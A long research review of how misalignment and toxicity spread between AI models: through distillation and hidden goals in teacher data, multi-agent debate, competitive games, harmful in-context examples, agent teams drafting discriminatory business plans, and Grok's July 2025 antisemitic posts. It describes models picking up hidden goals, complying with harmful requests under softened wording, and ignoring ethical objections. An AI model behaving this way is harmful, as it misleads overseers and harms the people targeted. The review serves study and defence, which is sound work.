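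Self-descriptions can also protect a model. Tagade and colleagues found that mixing them into the data on unpopular tastes prevented misalignment better than ordinary helpful examples or inoculation prompting did, though they worked less well against insecure code.

### Distillation from a safety teacher

Training a student to imitate a teacher is called distillation, and developers can use it to pass on good behaviour as well. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher only scores it. Each token earns the reward

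log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token),

where p is the probability that each model gives to that token. Suppose a student writes an insult with probability 0.1 where a polite teacher would do so with probability 0.001. The reward is log 0.01, or about −4.6, and training makes the insult less likely. If the teacher is the ruder of the two, the same formula makes the student ruder.

Askin and colleagues tested whether teachers could pass on both misalignment and alignment to students, using models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment when they scored harmless text that the students had written, and the effect was stronger than when students trained on text written by the teacher. Changing the text altered how much misalignment passed to the students, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks it appeared in. An aligned teacher also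 made misaligned students behave well again.

Using a different base model for the student may offer less protection with this method. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although their version used the teacher's full set of probabilities. The student can learn from the probability of the word "bear" even if the word never appears in the text. When they used only the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

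Reflection used on-policy distillation to merge expert models into Beam, the large open-weight model whose web text it had also filtered. It had trained one expert for agentic work such as software engineering and handled alignment separately. In such a merger, a safety expert can score answers to dangerous requests while a capability expert scores the rest. How well this worked can't be judged from Beam's refusal rate, because Reflection also used reinforcement learning for safety. If the experts are all versions of one base model, a bad habit of the capability expert can also pass to the student along with its skills.

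### Records, tests and the choice of teacher

According to Live Science, Cloud and colleagues argue that safety evaluations may have to cover where models and data come from, as well as how models behave. A developer would need to record which model wrote each dataset, what instructions it was given, and what it was trained on. If the model later turns out to be hostile, the developer can use the record to find every dataset and successor that needs attention. Recording only the model's name isn't enough, as the link between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shows.

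Records matter most when data comes from outside. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, told Live Science that an attacker could train a hidden goal into a model and publish useful data written by it. If someone else then fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their model might acquire the goal. He considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

Developers should also test the teacher before using its data, since tests on the data can miss the problem. The usual questions aren't enough, because Dubiński and colleagues' models seemed aligned until a prompt resembled their training data. Even a good measurement of the teacher isn't enough to predict what the student will learn. Tang and colleagues made teachers with nearly equal preferences for bears by placing the key statements at either the beginning or the end of their training documents. The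 teachers trained with the statements at the beginning passed on much less of the preference. Developers can learn more from a small trial in which they fine-tune one student on the teacher's data and another on data from the original model, then compare the two students.

Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's is the simplest precaution for number-like data, and a useful but weaker one for prose. It can also reduce the student's quality. Kitkana and Arora note that distillation often works better when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher's. A developer who needs that advantage has to rely more on knowing the teacher is safe.

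## A hostile agent in conversation with a safe one

Each agent in a conversation reads the other's messages before it replies, so the two can influence each other without changing each other's parameters. A safe agent could make a hostile one more polite, or it could pick up some of the hostility. Experiments have found both effects, sometimes within the same pair.

### Debating a safer model

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Researchers had mostly used the method to make answers more accurate. Chern, Fan and Liu (*Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, 2024) tested whether it also reduces toxicity. Their models, from the Llama-2 and GPT-3 families, are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it measured toxicity in both debate partners.

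The agents answered 100 messages that people had written to provoke Anthropic's models. One message asked for the meanest possible prank, another for help with making crack cocaine. Each agent first answered alone. It then received its partner's answer, with an instruction to use it carefully as advice, and wrote a new answer. A second round followed in the same way.

The safe agent was the chat version of Llama-2, which has safety training, with an added instruction to be harmless. The hostile agent was an uncensored version trained further on unfiltered conversations, and Chern and colleagues forced its answers to begin with "Sure, here is". They also tested the base version.

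The table gives average scores from a classifier that the researchers built by fine-tuning Llama-2. On a set of hostile conversations with chatbots, its F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.48 for Perspective.

| Agent | Partner | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Safe | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Hostile | Hostile | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hostile | None, revises its own answer | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
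| Base | Safe | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Base | None, revises its own answer | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Safe | Hostile | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Safe | Base | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The hostile agent's score fell by 0.19 in debate with the safe one, but it fell by about half as much when the agent revised its own answer alone, so the safe partner accounts for roughly 0.10 of the drop. The base model did slightly better by revising alone than by debating.

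The safe agent got worse by about 0.08 after debating the hostile model, and by almost the same amount after debating the base model. Chern and colleagues didn't have the safe agent revise its own answer without a partner, so part of this change may come from being asked again. Perspective scores barely changed, from 0.078 before the debate to 0.081 after it.

Debate is a poor choice for a developer who already has the safe model. The safe model's first answer scored 0.28 for toxicity, and both agents scored at least 0.36 after the debate. Debate makes more sense when the developer doesn't know which agent is hostile.

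In a further test, one agent's answer stayed fixed while the other revised its own for five rounds. Most of the change came in the first two rounds, and the hostile agent changed its answer more than the safe one did. Chern and colleagues conclude that safe agents influence hostile ones more than the reverse, though this depends on the models.

In one pair of GPT-3 models, however, both agents' scores rose. Both were text-davinci-003, one with a harmful prompt and one with no instruction about safety. Over two rounds, the neutral agent's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 and the harmful agent's from 0.67 to 0.83. By contrast, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had more safety training and was told to be harmless, stayed just under 0.2 when it debated a weaker harmful model, whose score fell from 0.78 to 0.58. An agent without safety instructions may be polite on its own but easily influenced by a hostile partner.

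A hostile agent can get a lower toxicity score while still complying with a harmful request. In an example that Chern and colleagues present as a success, an agent first lists crimes and suggests resources for committing them. After reading its partner's refusal, it replies that it can still help, but adds a warning about jail and fines, which may lower its toxicity score.

### Replies that quote the abuse

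A safe agent's toxicity score can also rise because it repeats an insult to answer it. Takács's *The Toxicity Echo Effect* describes this in 850 simulated conversations between open models. Savalera, a small group, ran the conversations with its own software and published the report on its own website. The report should count as preliminary evidence, particularly because some of its figures are inconsistent.

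In 450 of the conversations, the agents discussed everyday subjects such as morning routines. In the other 400, Mistral-7B was prompted to write intentionally toxic messages for up to 12 rounds. The responder was one of six open models, including Mistral-7B, acting as a helpful assistant. Detoxify scored every message for toxicity, with a threshold of 0.5.

The report's two main percentages both come from the hostile conversations. The initiator exceeded that threshold in 98.1% of its messages (3,975 of 4,050), which only confirms that the prompt worked. The actual result is that the responders exceeded it in 1.7% of theirs (68 of 4,050).

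According to the text, these 68 messages came from 31 of the 400 conversations, or about 8%. But the results for individual models imply 50 conversations per model, or 300 in total, which would make the share about 10%. The report also gives 68 as the number of affected conversations in one place, but this must be a slip, because the figures for the six models add up to 68 messages in 31 conversations.

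Most of the toxic replies seem to have been attempts to help. In one, the responder quoted the initiator's insults and answered each calmly, but Detoxify scored the quoted words as toxic. The 1.7% therefore probably overstates how often responders became hostile.

Takács also found that the toxic replies shared two-word sequences with the initiator's messages in 30 of the 31 conversations. This overlap is weak evidence of quotation, and less convincing than the printed examples, because any two messages in a conversation are likely to share a few common word pairs.

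Takács's claims about differences between models rest on very few cases. Qwen2.5-7B had the most toxic replies per affected conversation, seven, but only one of its conversations was affected. The timing of the toxic replies also gives no reason to think that the risk grows during a conversation. Takács infers that long exposure makes a model less safe, because the first toxic reply came on average between the third and sixth rounds. But if the risk were small and the same in all 12 rounds, a single toxic reply would come at round 6.5 on average, and the first of several would come earlier.

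Responders might be less resistant in other roles. In Wang, Goyal and colleagues' staged discussions, a hostile participant made the other agents' messages more toxic. An agent that quotes an insult, even with good intentions, keeps it in the context, where every later agent reads it again.

### Drift in competitive games

A hostile partner can change an agent's stated attitudes without making its language abusive. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "misalignment contagion" for the spread of bad behaviour through conversation. It studies this spread in three games in which everyone gains from cooperation, but players may be tempted to exploit the others or afraid to trust them.

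In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Three agents played for five rounds. In each round, they exchanged one short message and then chose separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two.

Each agent was given a persona through a system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context. The default prompt described a competitive game player who reads the instructions carefully. The benevolent prompt added honesty and concern for others, while the malicious one instructed the agent to win by any means, including lying. The researchers measured changes only in a default agent, which played with either two other default agents or one benevolent and one malicious agent.

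Before and after each game, the default agent answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. A trait score is the share of answers that match the trait. The table shows how much two of the scores changed during the game. Machiavellianism here means a willingness to manipulate people. The last two columns show remedies tried in the mixed group.

| Model | Trait | All default | Mixed group | System prompt repeated | Implicit traits added |
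|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Agreeableness | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Machiavellianism | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agreeableness | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Machiavellianism | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Agreeableness | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
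| gpt-oss-120b | Agreeableness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Machiavellianism | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Llama and DeepSeek drifted towards antisocial answers even when no agent in the group was malicious, so the competition itself had an effect. Contagion can explain only the additional drift in the mixed group. Averaged over the four antisocial traits that Chang and colleagues measured, that additional drift was about 25 percentage points for Llama and 9 for DeepSeek, but only 1 or 2 for Qwen and gpt-oss.

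The default agent may also have reacted to the malicious agent's actions rather than adopted its attitude. An agent could reasonably become less trusting of a partner that promises to cooperate and then defects. Separating the two explanations would require testing the default agent against an opponent that defects just as often but has no malicious prompt.

None of this measures toxicity, and the conversations that Chang and colleagues print are mostly polite. In one game of chicken, a player broke an agreement, then apologised and promised to rebuild trust. In the next round, it agreed to cooperate again and then exploited both of its partners. One of them complained about the betrayal without insulting anybody. A toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag such an exchange.

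### Repeating the prompt or restating the model's traits

Repeating an agent's system prompt is a common idea for keeping it in its role. As a conversation gets longer, a model gives less weight to the instructions at the start, and repetition brings them back to the end of the context. Chang and colleagues repeated the prompt before each of the default agent's turns. The drift became worse for Llama and DeepSeek. Qwen's answers, which had become less Machiavellian during the game without the repetition, became more so with it.

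Their explanation is that the system prompt describes only part of the character a model brings to the game. Before play, the default agents scored high on cooperative traits, although their prompt doesn't mention kindness or cooperation. It describes the agent as a competitive game player, so each repetition emphasised competition.

Chang and colleagues also name fading attention to the prompt as one cause of the drift, but their results give little support to this. The games were short, with an average context of fewer than 1,900 tokens by the last turn, and if fading attention caused the drift, repeating the prompt should have reduced it. Repetition would probably work better with a prompt that asks for cooperation, but they didn't report results for repeating the benevolent agent's prompt.

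Their alternative, steering with implicit traits, puts the missing part of the character into words. The procedure needs no access to the model's parameters or activations:

1. Give the model its system prompt and measure its 12 trait scores before the game.
2. Select every trait with a score above 0.85.
3. Draw statements that express those traits at random from the question sets.
4. Before the agent's turns, repeat the system prompt and add that the agent adheres to these statements.

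For a model that scores high on agreeableness, the added statement might be that it is important to treat others with kindness and respect. With such statements at every turn, Llama's Machiavellianism rose by 0.04 instead of 0.36, and DeepSeek's fell slightly. Llama's willingness to say that the ends justify the means still rose by 0.20, compared with 0.31 without any remedy.

The statements have to appear often. When the researchers added them before each turn with a probability of one in four, Llama's Machiavellianism rose by 0.39, about as much as with no remedy. That comparison is rough because the runs with less frequent statements covered only the prisoner's dilemma.

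The test is also partly circular, because the reminders come from the same question sets as the final questionnaire. An agent can score well by agreeing with statements it has just read. The lower scores for antisocial traits are better evidence, since the reminders almost never come from those sets. Still, rejecting manipulation on a questionnaire is easier than rejecting it during an interaction.

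Chang and colleagues report who won the games, but not how often the agents cooperated. Compared with repeating the system prompt alone, the reminders raised the default agent's win rate in three of the four models and lowered it in gpt-oss from 41% to 20%. Neither result shows whether the agent treated the others better, and nobody has tested here whether the method would stop an agent from answering insults with insults.

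### Harmful text as an example or as evidence

The way a system presents harmful text to a model can matter as much as the text itself. A few examples of bad advice in the context can make some models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, much as fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain does. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the bad advice the same and changed only its presentation.

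The experiment gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about either risky investments or extreme sports. In one version, the answers appeared as examples of how the assistant responds, each after a user's question, and the prompt ended where the assistant's next response would go. In the other, the same answers appeared as extracts from documents for the model to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most on other subjects, and a second model judged whether each answer was coherent and clearly misaligned.

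With the examples, the rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. With the documents, the rate was below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten selections of harmful answers used for each subject, and also on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. People who judged a sample of the answers without knowing which condition they came from found the same difference.

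Liu and colleagues changed one feature of the presentation at a time to find out which mattered. The question-and-answer layout had no effect when a label described the answers as bad examples or as other people's cases. With a log of the assistant's supposed earlier responses, 3.9% of answers were misaligned. Asking the model to continue in the same style raised that rate to 52.3%, and raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%. When safe advice replaced the harmful advice, the rate stayed at 0% even with this request.

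They then placed the harmful answers in real chat histories, either as the assistant's own earlier turns or as tool results. Without a request to continue in the same style, neither version produced more than 4.8% misaligned answers. With the request, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points in both versions. Grok 4.1 was more sensitive to the source, with rates of 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the answers appeared as its own, but below 2% when they appeared as tool results.

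These results suggest several rules for formatting a transcript that several agents share:

- Put another agent's messages in separate turns, with its name, and never among the turns of the agent that is about to reply.
- Keep tool results separate from what the assistant wrote.
- Avoid ending a pasted conversation with an empty line for the next speaker, unless the agent really should carry on in the same manner.
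- Don't ask an agent to match the tone of a discussion that may contain abuse.

A developer can easily break the third rule by pasting an entire discussion into one message and asking the model for the next contribution. That prompt closely resembles the examples that misled Gemini, and it turns a hostile discussion into a pattern for the model to complete.

A system message can also help. Liu and colleagues wrote user messages that presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue, sometimes by falsely claiming authority. These messages produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message described this material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers for each combination of attack and subject were misaligned. They didn't test attacks designed to get around the system message. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, likewise found that a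 short warning in the system prompt strongly reduced the spread of harmful ideas between agents.

Not every model needs this protection, since GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents. Correct labels don't prevent every kind of influence. In Chang and colleagues' games, each message from another player arrived in a separate turn headed with that player's number, yet Llama still drifted.

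The harmful text in these experiments was bad advice rather than abuse. In a typical misaligned answer, Gemini advised a lonely user living abroad to cut off their remaining support. Models might treat insults differently, since safety training targets insults more directly. Repeating the experiment with a hostile discussion and a toxicity classifier would be straightforward and would provide more evidence about toxic output than either of the 2026 studies does.

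### Teams of aligned agents

Agents can also make each other behave worse when none of them is hostile. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams built from the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks a consultancy had to write a business plan, and in two a software team had to write a program. Each task made it profitable to do something unethical.

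The measure was an ethics score, not a toxicity score. A grading model scored the business plans using criteria adapted from the published principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, such as dignity and non-discrimination. A separate score measured how well each plan met the client's goals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on meeting the client's goals and 0.48 lower on ethics.

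In one task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans and noted that poor and minority customers brought in the most money. A single agent refused to exploit these customers and proposed fairer products instead. A team of agents proposed to find them by postcode, encourage them to refinance, and document the bank's reasons in case regulators asked. The proposal is discriminatory in effect, but it is written in ordinary business prose that a toxicity classifier would probably pass.

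Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to see how this happened. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent that only calculated revenue didn't consider who would pay. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but in many cases the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them, so the concerns often failed to spread through the team. In the software teams, agents reviewing each other's work often ran the existing tests and approved it.

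Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explains only about a fifth of the difference. Crowdworkers who didn't know which system had written a plan also rated single agents as more ethical, with an average score of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams. Their scores agreed only moderately with the grading model's.

In 90 sampled consultancies, the researchers also varied how many agents were prompted to ignore ethics. Adding even a few such agents to a team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain for the business. The other agents often recognised the problem but tended to add cautious wording to the plan rather than block it. In the debate experiment, a hostile agent similarly softened its answer after reading a refusal.

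With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and almost disappeared in a program for treating hospital patients, but it stayed at 0.14 in a program for recommending news. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its teammates correctly formatted emails.

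## Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

In the experiments with Gemini, harmful text in the context had much more influence when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same style. In July 2025, Grok, a commercial chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, ran for most of a day with a similar instruction and published antisemitic posts. Grok answers users of Musk's social network X when they write "@grok" in a post.

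Grok on X was a single model, not a multi-agent system. But it resembled an agent on a shared message board, because it read threads written by others and posted its replies in them.

### What the account posted

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes the new version as telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI also changed the software that passes posts to the model, a change it explained only afterwards.

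On July 8, Grok's account praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

Several replies concerned a supposed "Cindy Steinberg", whom Grok accused of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. CBS News reported that users noticed Grok had identified the wrong person and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok admitted the error several times but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. Having a correction in the context was evidently not enough to change the tone of its later comments.

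X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, complained about the posts. X removed posts the same day, according to KSL's *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints*. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. In its later statement, xAI didn't say how many antisemitic posts the account had published.

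### From a user's post to a published reply

xAI apologised late on July 11 and explained what it thought had gone wrong. The update had added a set of old instructions to Grok's context, which xAI no longer meant to use. The company described the fault as "upstream" of the bot and independent of the language model, meaning that the model's weights were the same as before.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove or change one part of a system at a time. It blamed three of the added lines:

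- One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.
- Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last told Grok to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its other values. They also made it reinforce views that users had already brought up, including hate speech earlier in the thread. The path from a user's post to a hateful reply would then be as follows:

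1. A user mentions @grok in a thread that contains an extremist post.
2. xAI's software builds the context from Grok's usual instructions, the added lines and posts from the thread.
3. The model reads the extremist post along with the instruction to reflect its tone. A hateful reply follows that instruction, while a refusal goes against it.
4. The software publishes the reply under Grok's name.
5. The reply becomes part of the thread, so the model may read it the next time somebody mentions @grok there.

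The fifth step is an inference from how threads work, but it fits xAI's remark about reinforcement. The instruction not to repeat information may also have made matters worse, because a model that has to match a hateful post without repeating it has to add something of its own.

On July 9, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This explanation fits the cases in which users provoked the bot, but not the Nazi references nobody had asked for. The line about not being afraid to offend explains those better, because it applies whatever the thread contains.

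Microsoft had a similar failure in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that it withdrew within a day because users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Some of those messages only repeated users' words, which Tay would do on request, whereas Grok wrote new abuse.

The mechanism xAI describes would work in any component that reads unfiltered posts and is instructed to match their tone. Such a component can publish abuse without a change in its weights, so a developer who tests only the model will miss the problem. xAI says it tests each new model by itself and then as part of the X bot. It doesn't say in its statement whether the July update, which changed only the surrounding software, went through the same tests. A developer can guard against the problem by repeating the tests on hostile threads whenever any text that reaches the model changes, including text that another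 program adds automatically.

### Whether training was to blame

Simon McCallum, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, blames fine-tuning instead. His comment appears in Mew's *AIs behaving badly*, a collection of expert reactions to Betley and colleagues' paper on emergent misalignment. McCallum says that Musk tried to retrain Grok to give "non woke" answers and that this led to the racist comments and the name MechaHitler. He offers no evidence, doesn't discuss xAI's explanation, and wrongly dates the events to the beginning of 2025.

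Others had suspected that training caused the posts before xAI gave its explanation. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. But he was considering only the published prompt line about politically incorrect claims, because xAI hadn't yet disclosed the others. Read argues in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that editing a prompt generally isn't enough to change a chatbot's personality so completely.

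Read mentions a more specific suspicion, that xAI trained Grok on the replies Musk got when he asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". It isn't known whether xAI used those replies, according to a CBS News explainer.

xAI may instead have replaced the model altogether. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that the update was probably an early, unannounced release of Grok 4, which xAI presented that week. One Grok post attributed the problem to "an earlier model iteration", but this isn't evidence either way, because a language model can't observe which version of the software produced an earlier post and can only generate a plausible explanation.

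The claim that instructions can change Grok quickly has better support. Lucas Hansen of the AI education nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a model's behaviour without a full update. The Decoder describes New York Times tests in which small changes to Grok's prompt moved its answers to the political right. However, its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, and a shift in political opinion is a much smaller change than praise for Hitler.

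The table shows what each explanation predicts and what is publicly known.

| Evidence | If the instructions were to blame | If new training was to blame | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and threads, without the three lines | Hateful replies stop | Hateful replies continue | xAI reports ablations but gives no figures |
| Same model in xAI's other products | Normal replies | Hateful replies there too | xAI says no other service was affected |
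| Replies in neutral threads on July 8 | Fewer hateful replies than in hostile threads | Hateful replies in both | Press reports describe some, but X deleted many posts |
| Record of which model ran on X | No change on July 7 | New version around July 7 | xAI's statement includes no such record |

Outsiders can't confirm that the three lines ever existed in this form. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Simon Willison, a programmer who follows language models closely, reports that the line about offending people isn't in the history of Grok's published prompts. This doesn't refute xAI, which began publishing the prompts only in May 2025 and says the July lines were old ones added by separate software.

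Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, gathered 182,707 threads containing Grok's replies from March to early October 2025 and ran Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, on the replies. It flagged 366 (0.09%), mostly for obscene language or mild toxicity. Three people read all 366 and found that, in many of them, users had asked Grok to play a character or Grok had picked up the user's hostile tone. In one thread, a user swore at Grok, which then gave a correct but swearword-filled explanation of why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water.

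Detoxify flagged no reply in the collection as an attack on someone's identity, although the collection covers July 8. The antisemitic posts are therefore either missing or unflagged. X had deleted many of them, and sampling was reduced in July, so the researchers call their toxicity rate a lower bound.

One of the flagged insults includes the date it was written, March 17, 2025. Grok called a user a "dipshit" while explaining why a page had disappeared from a Pentagon website. Grok could therefore already insult people almost four months before the July update. xAI may have been using the old instructions or similar ones then, but the insult could equally have come from the model's training.

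The two explanations can also both be true. An instruction to speak bluntly, very similar to the first line xAI blamed, brought back the misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models. If Grok's training had left it with a similar weakness, removing the line would stop the hateful posts, and xAI's ablations would identify the instructions as the cause even though training had contributed.

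Anyone could test this by giving the three lines and a set of hostile threads to models from other companies. If those models stayed polite, something about Grok itself must have contributed. For now, xAI's explanation is better supported than McCallum's, because xAI identified a specific change whose timing matches the posts. But xAI is responsible for the failure and hasn't released the results that would let others check its explanation.

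### Fixes and later incidents

xAI says that it deleted the added instructions and reorganised the system to prevent further abuse. It then ran simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the posts, and it added monitoring and further checks before releases. On July 8, it had also announced a ban on hate speech before Grok posts on X. Such a check before publication has the advantage of working whatever the cause, but the announcement didn't explain how it worked or how much it would block.

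xAI also removed the published line about politically incorrect claims, though not for long. About a week later, MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the same wording in the published prompt for Grok 4. If the line had been enough to cause the July posts, its return should have brought them back. The argument is only suggestive, since xAI had changed other things in the meantime.

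xAI keeps Grok's prompts in a public repository on GitHub, and it promised to add the new prompt for the X bot. Willison points out that the company updates the repository by hand, and recommends that every new prompt appear there automatically. Even that would have missed the July fault if it covered only the main prompt and not text that other software adds later.

Content from the July posts soon re-entered Grok's context through web search. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the joke about MechaHitler. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and the instruction it added to the prompt not to base answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI. Deleting the original posts couldn't keep their content out of Grok's searches because other people had already copied and discussed them.

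In March 2026, Sky News reported that X was urgently investigating "hate-filled, racist posts" that Grok had written in response to users, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News as *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026). Reuters couldn't verify the video that accompanied the Sky News report, and X and xAI didn't immediately comment. It is unclear from the story whether users had asked for the abuse outright or Grok had again picked up the tone of a thread.

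In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered the removal of 50 posts after Grok insulted President Erdoğan and others. Poland's digital minister asked the European Union to investigate after Grok wrote obscene abuse about Prime Minister Donald Tusk. French authorities announced an investigation of Grok's replies that cast doubt on the Holocaust.

Later regulatory action has focused on other matters. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, discusses a European Commission investigation mainly in connection with images. In October 2026, the British regulator Ofcom said it was still concerned about how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X had become faster at moderating such content. Ofcom's warning is about X's removal of illegal posts in general,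 not about what Grok wrote.

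## Toxic posts and replies on Chirper.ai and Moltbook

Almost every account on Chirper.ai and Moltbook belongs to an agent, so agents there mostly read text from other agents, whereas people wrote most of the threads that Grok read. If toxic output spreads between models outside the laboratory, the spread should be visible on these two networks. Researchers have studied whether toxic posts lead to toxic replies on Chirper.ai, but have mostly counted harmful content on Moltbook.

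### Ten million posts and comments from Chirper.ai

People create an agent on Chirper.ai by describing its personality and interests in a prompt, and the agent then runs on its own. For *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) obtained 10.42 million posts and comments by about 75,000 agents belonging to more than 30,000 people. They analysed the English text, about three quarters of the total.

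Ten language models run the agents. Nous-Capybara, an open model with 34 billion parameters, wrote 48% of the content, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 34.7%, and GPT-4 wrote 0.3%. Most of the others are open models from small groups of enthusiasts, and the makers of some, such as dolphin and Spicyboros, trained them to refuse as little as possible. None of the ten is current, so newer models may behave differently.

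Chirper.ai doesn't document which posts it shows to an agent. Coppolillo and colleagues tried to work this out from the accounts each agent followed, but the result didn't match what the agents liked or commented on. They therefore counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it had commented on that post. They scored each post and comment with Detoxify and counted a text as toxic if its score was in the top 10% of all scores.

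They found that agents were more likely to have written a toxic comment the more posts they had answered, and that this increase was larger when those posts were toxic. They concluded that exposure is central to making agents toxic, and recommended monitoring what agents read.

### Exposure or just more attempts

Under this definition, every exposure is also a reply, so an agent with 100 exposures has written 100 comments and had 100 chances to write a toxic one. The threshold also labels a tenth of all content toxic by construction. If an agent writes toxic comments at a fixed rate of 10%, regardless of what it reads, the chance that at least one of 20 comments is toxic is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. For 50 comments, the chance is 99.5%.

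The curve should therefore rise even without any influence. Coppolillo and colleagues say that their findings don't change with a fixed threshold of 0.5, but a stricter threshold only slows the rise. If 2% of comments are toxic, the chance that a set of 150 includes at least one toxic comment is still 95%.

The same problem affects their correlations. For each agent, they counted the toxic and non-toxic posts it answered and the toxic and non-toxic replies it wrote to them. The table shows how closely these counts rise together across agents, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

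| | Non-toxic posts answered | Toxic posts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic replies | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| Toxic replies | 0.745 | 0.749 |

An agent that comments a lot has high counts in every category, so all four correlations mostly measure how active the agents are. The number of toxic replies correlates almost equally with the number of non-toxic posts and the number of toxic posts.

Coppolillo and colleagues also trained standard classifiers to predict whether an agent had ever written a toxic reply, using only the number of toxic posts it had answered. The classifiers were right for about 87% of agents. Always guessing "yes" would be right for 61%, the share of agents that had written a toxic reply, so the number of toxic posts clearly helps predict toxic replies. But much of its predictive value may again come from how active the agent was.

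Suppose half the agents write two comments each, the other half write 100, and every post and comment has a 10% chance of being toxic. About 60% of the agents will then have written a toxic comment. Guessing that an agent has done so only if it has answered more than two toxic posts will be right about 90% of the time, although no agent influences another. The real numbers of comments per agent will be less extreme, but a prediction accuracy of 87% is no evidence of influence.

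Comparing toxic with non-toxic posts looks more informative because it holds the number of posts constant, but it may not hold the total number of comments constant. If a tenth of posts are toxic, an agent that has answered 20 toxic posts has written about 200 comments in all, while one that has answered 20 non-toxic posts has written about 22. If the curves count any toxic comment by the agent, this difference alone would make the curve for toxic posts higher.

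Coppolillo and colleagues also compared posts in the top 5% of toxicity scores with those in the next 5% and found no significant difference in the replies. They suggest the effect levels off above a certain toxicity. But there should also be no difference if the curves only reflect activity.

### Influence-driven and spontaneous replies

To separate toxicity that agents pick up from toxicity they bring with them, Coppolillo and colleagues calculated two rates for each agent. The influence-driven toxic response rate is

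ITRR = toxic replies to toxic posts / toxic posts answered,

and the spontaneous toxic response rate is

STRR = toxic replies to non-toxic posts / all toxic replies.

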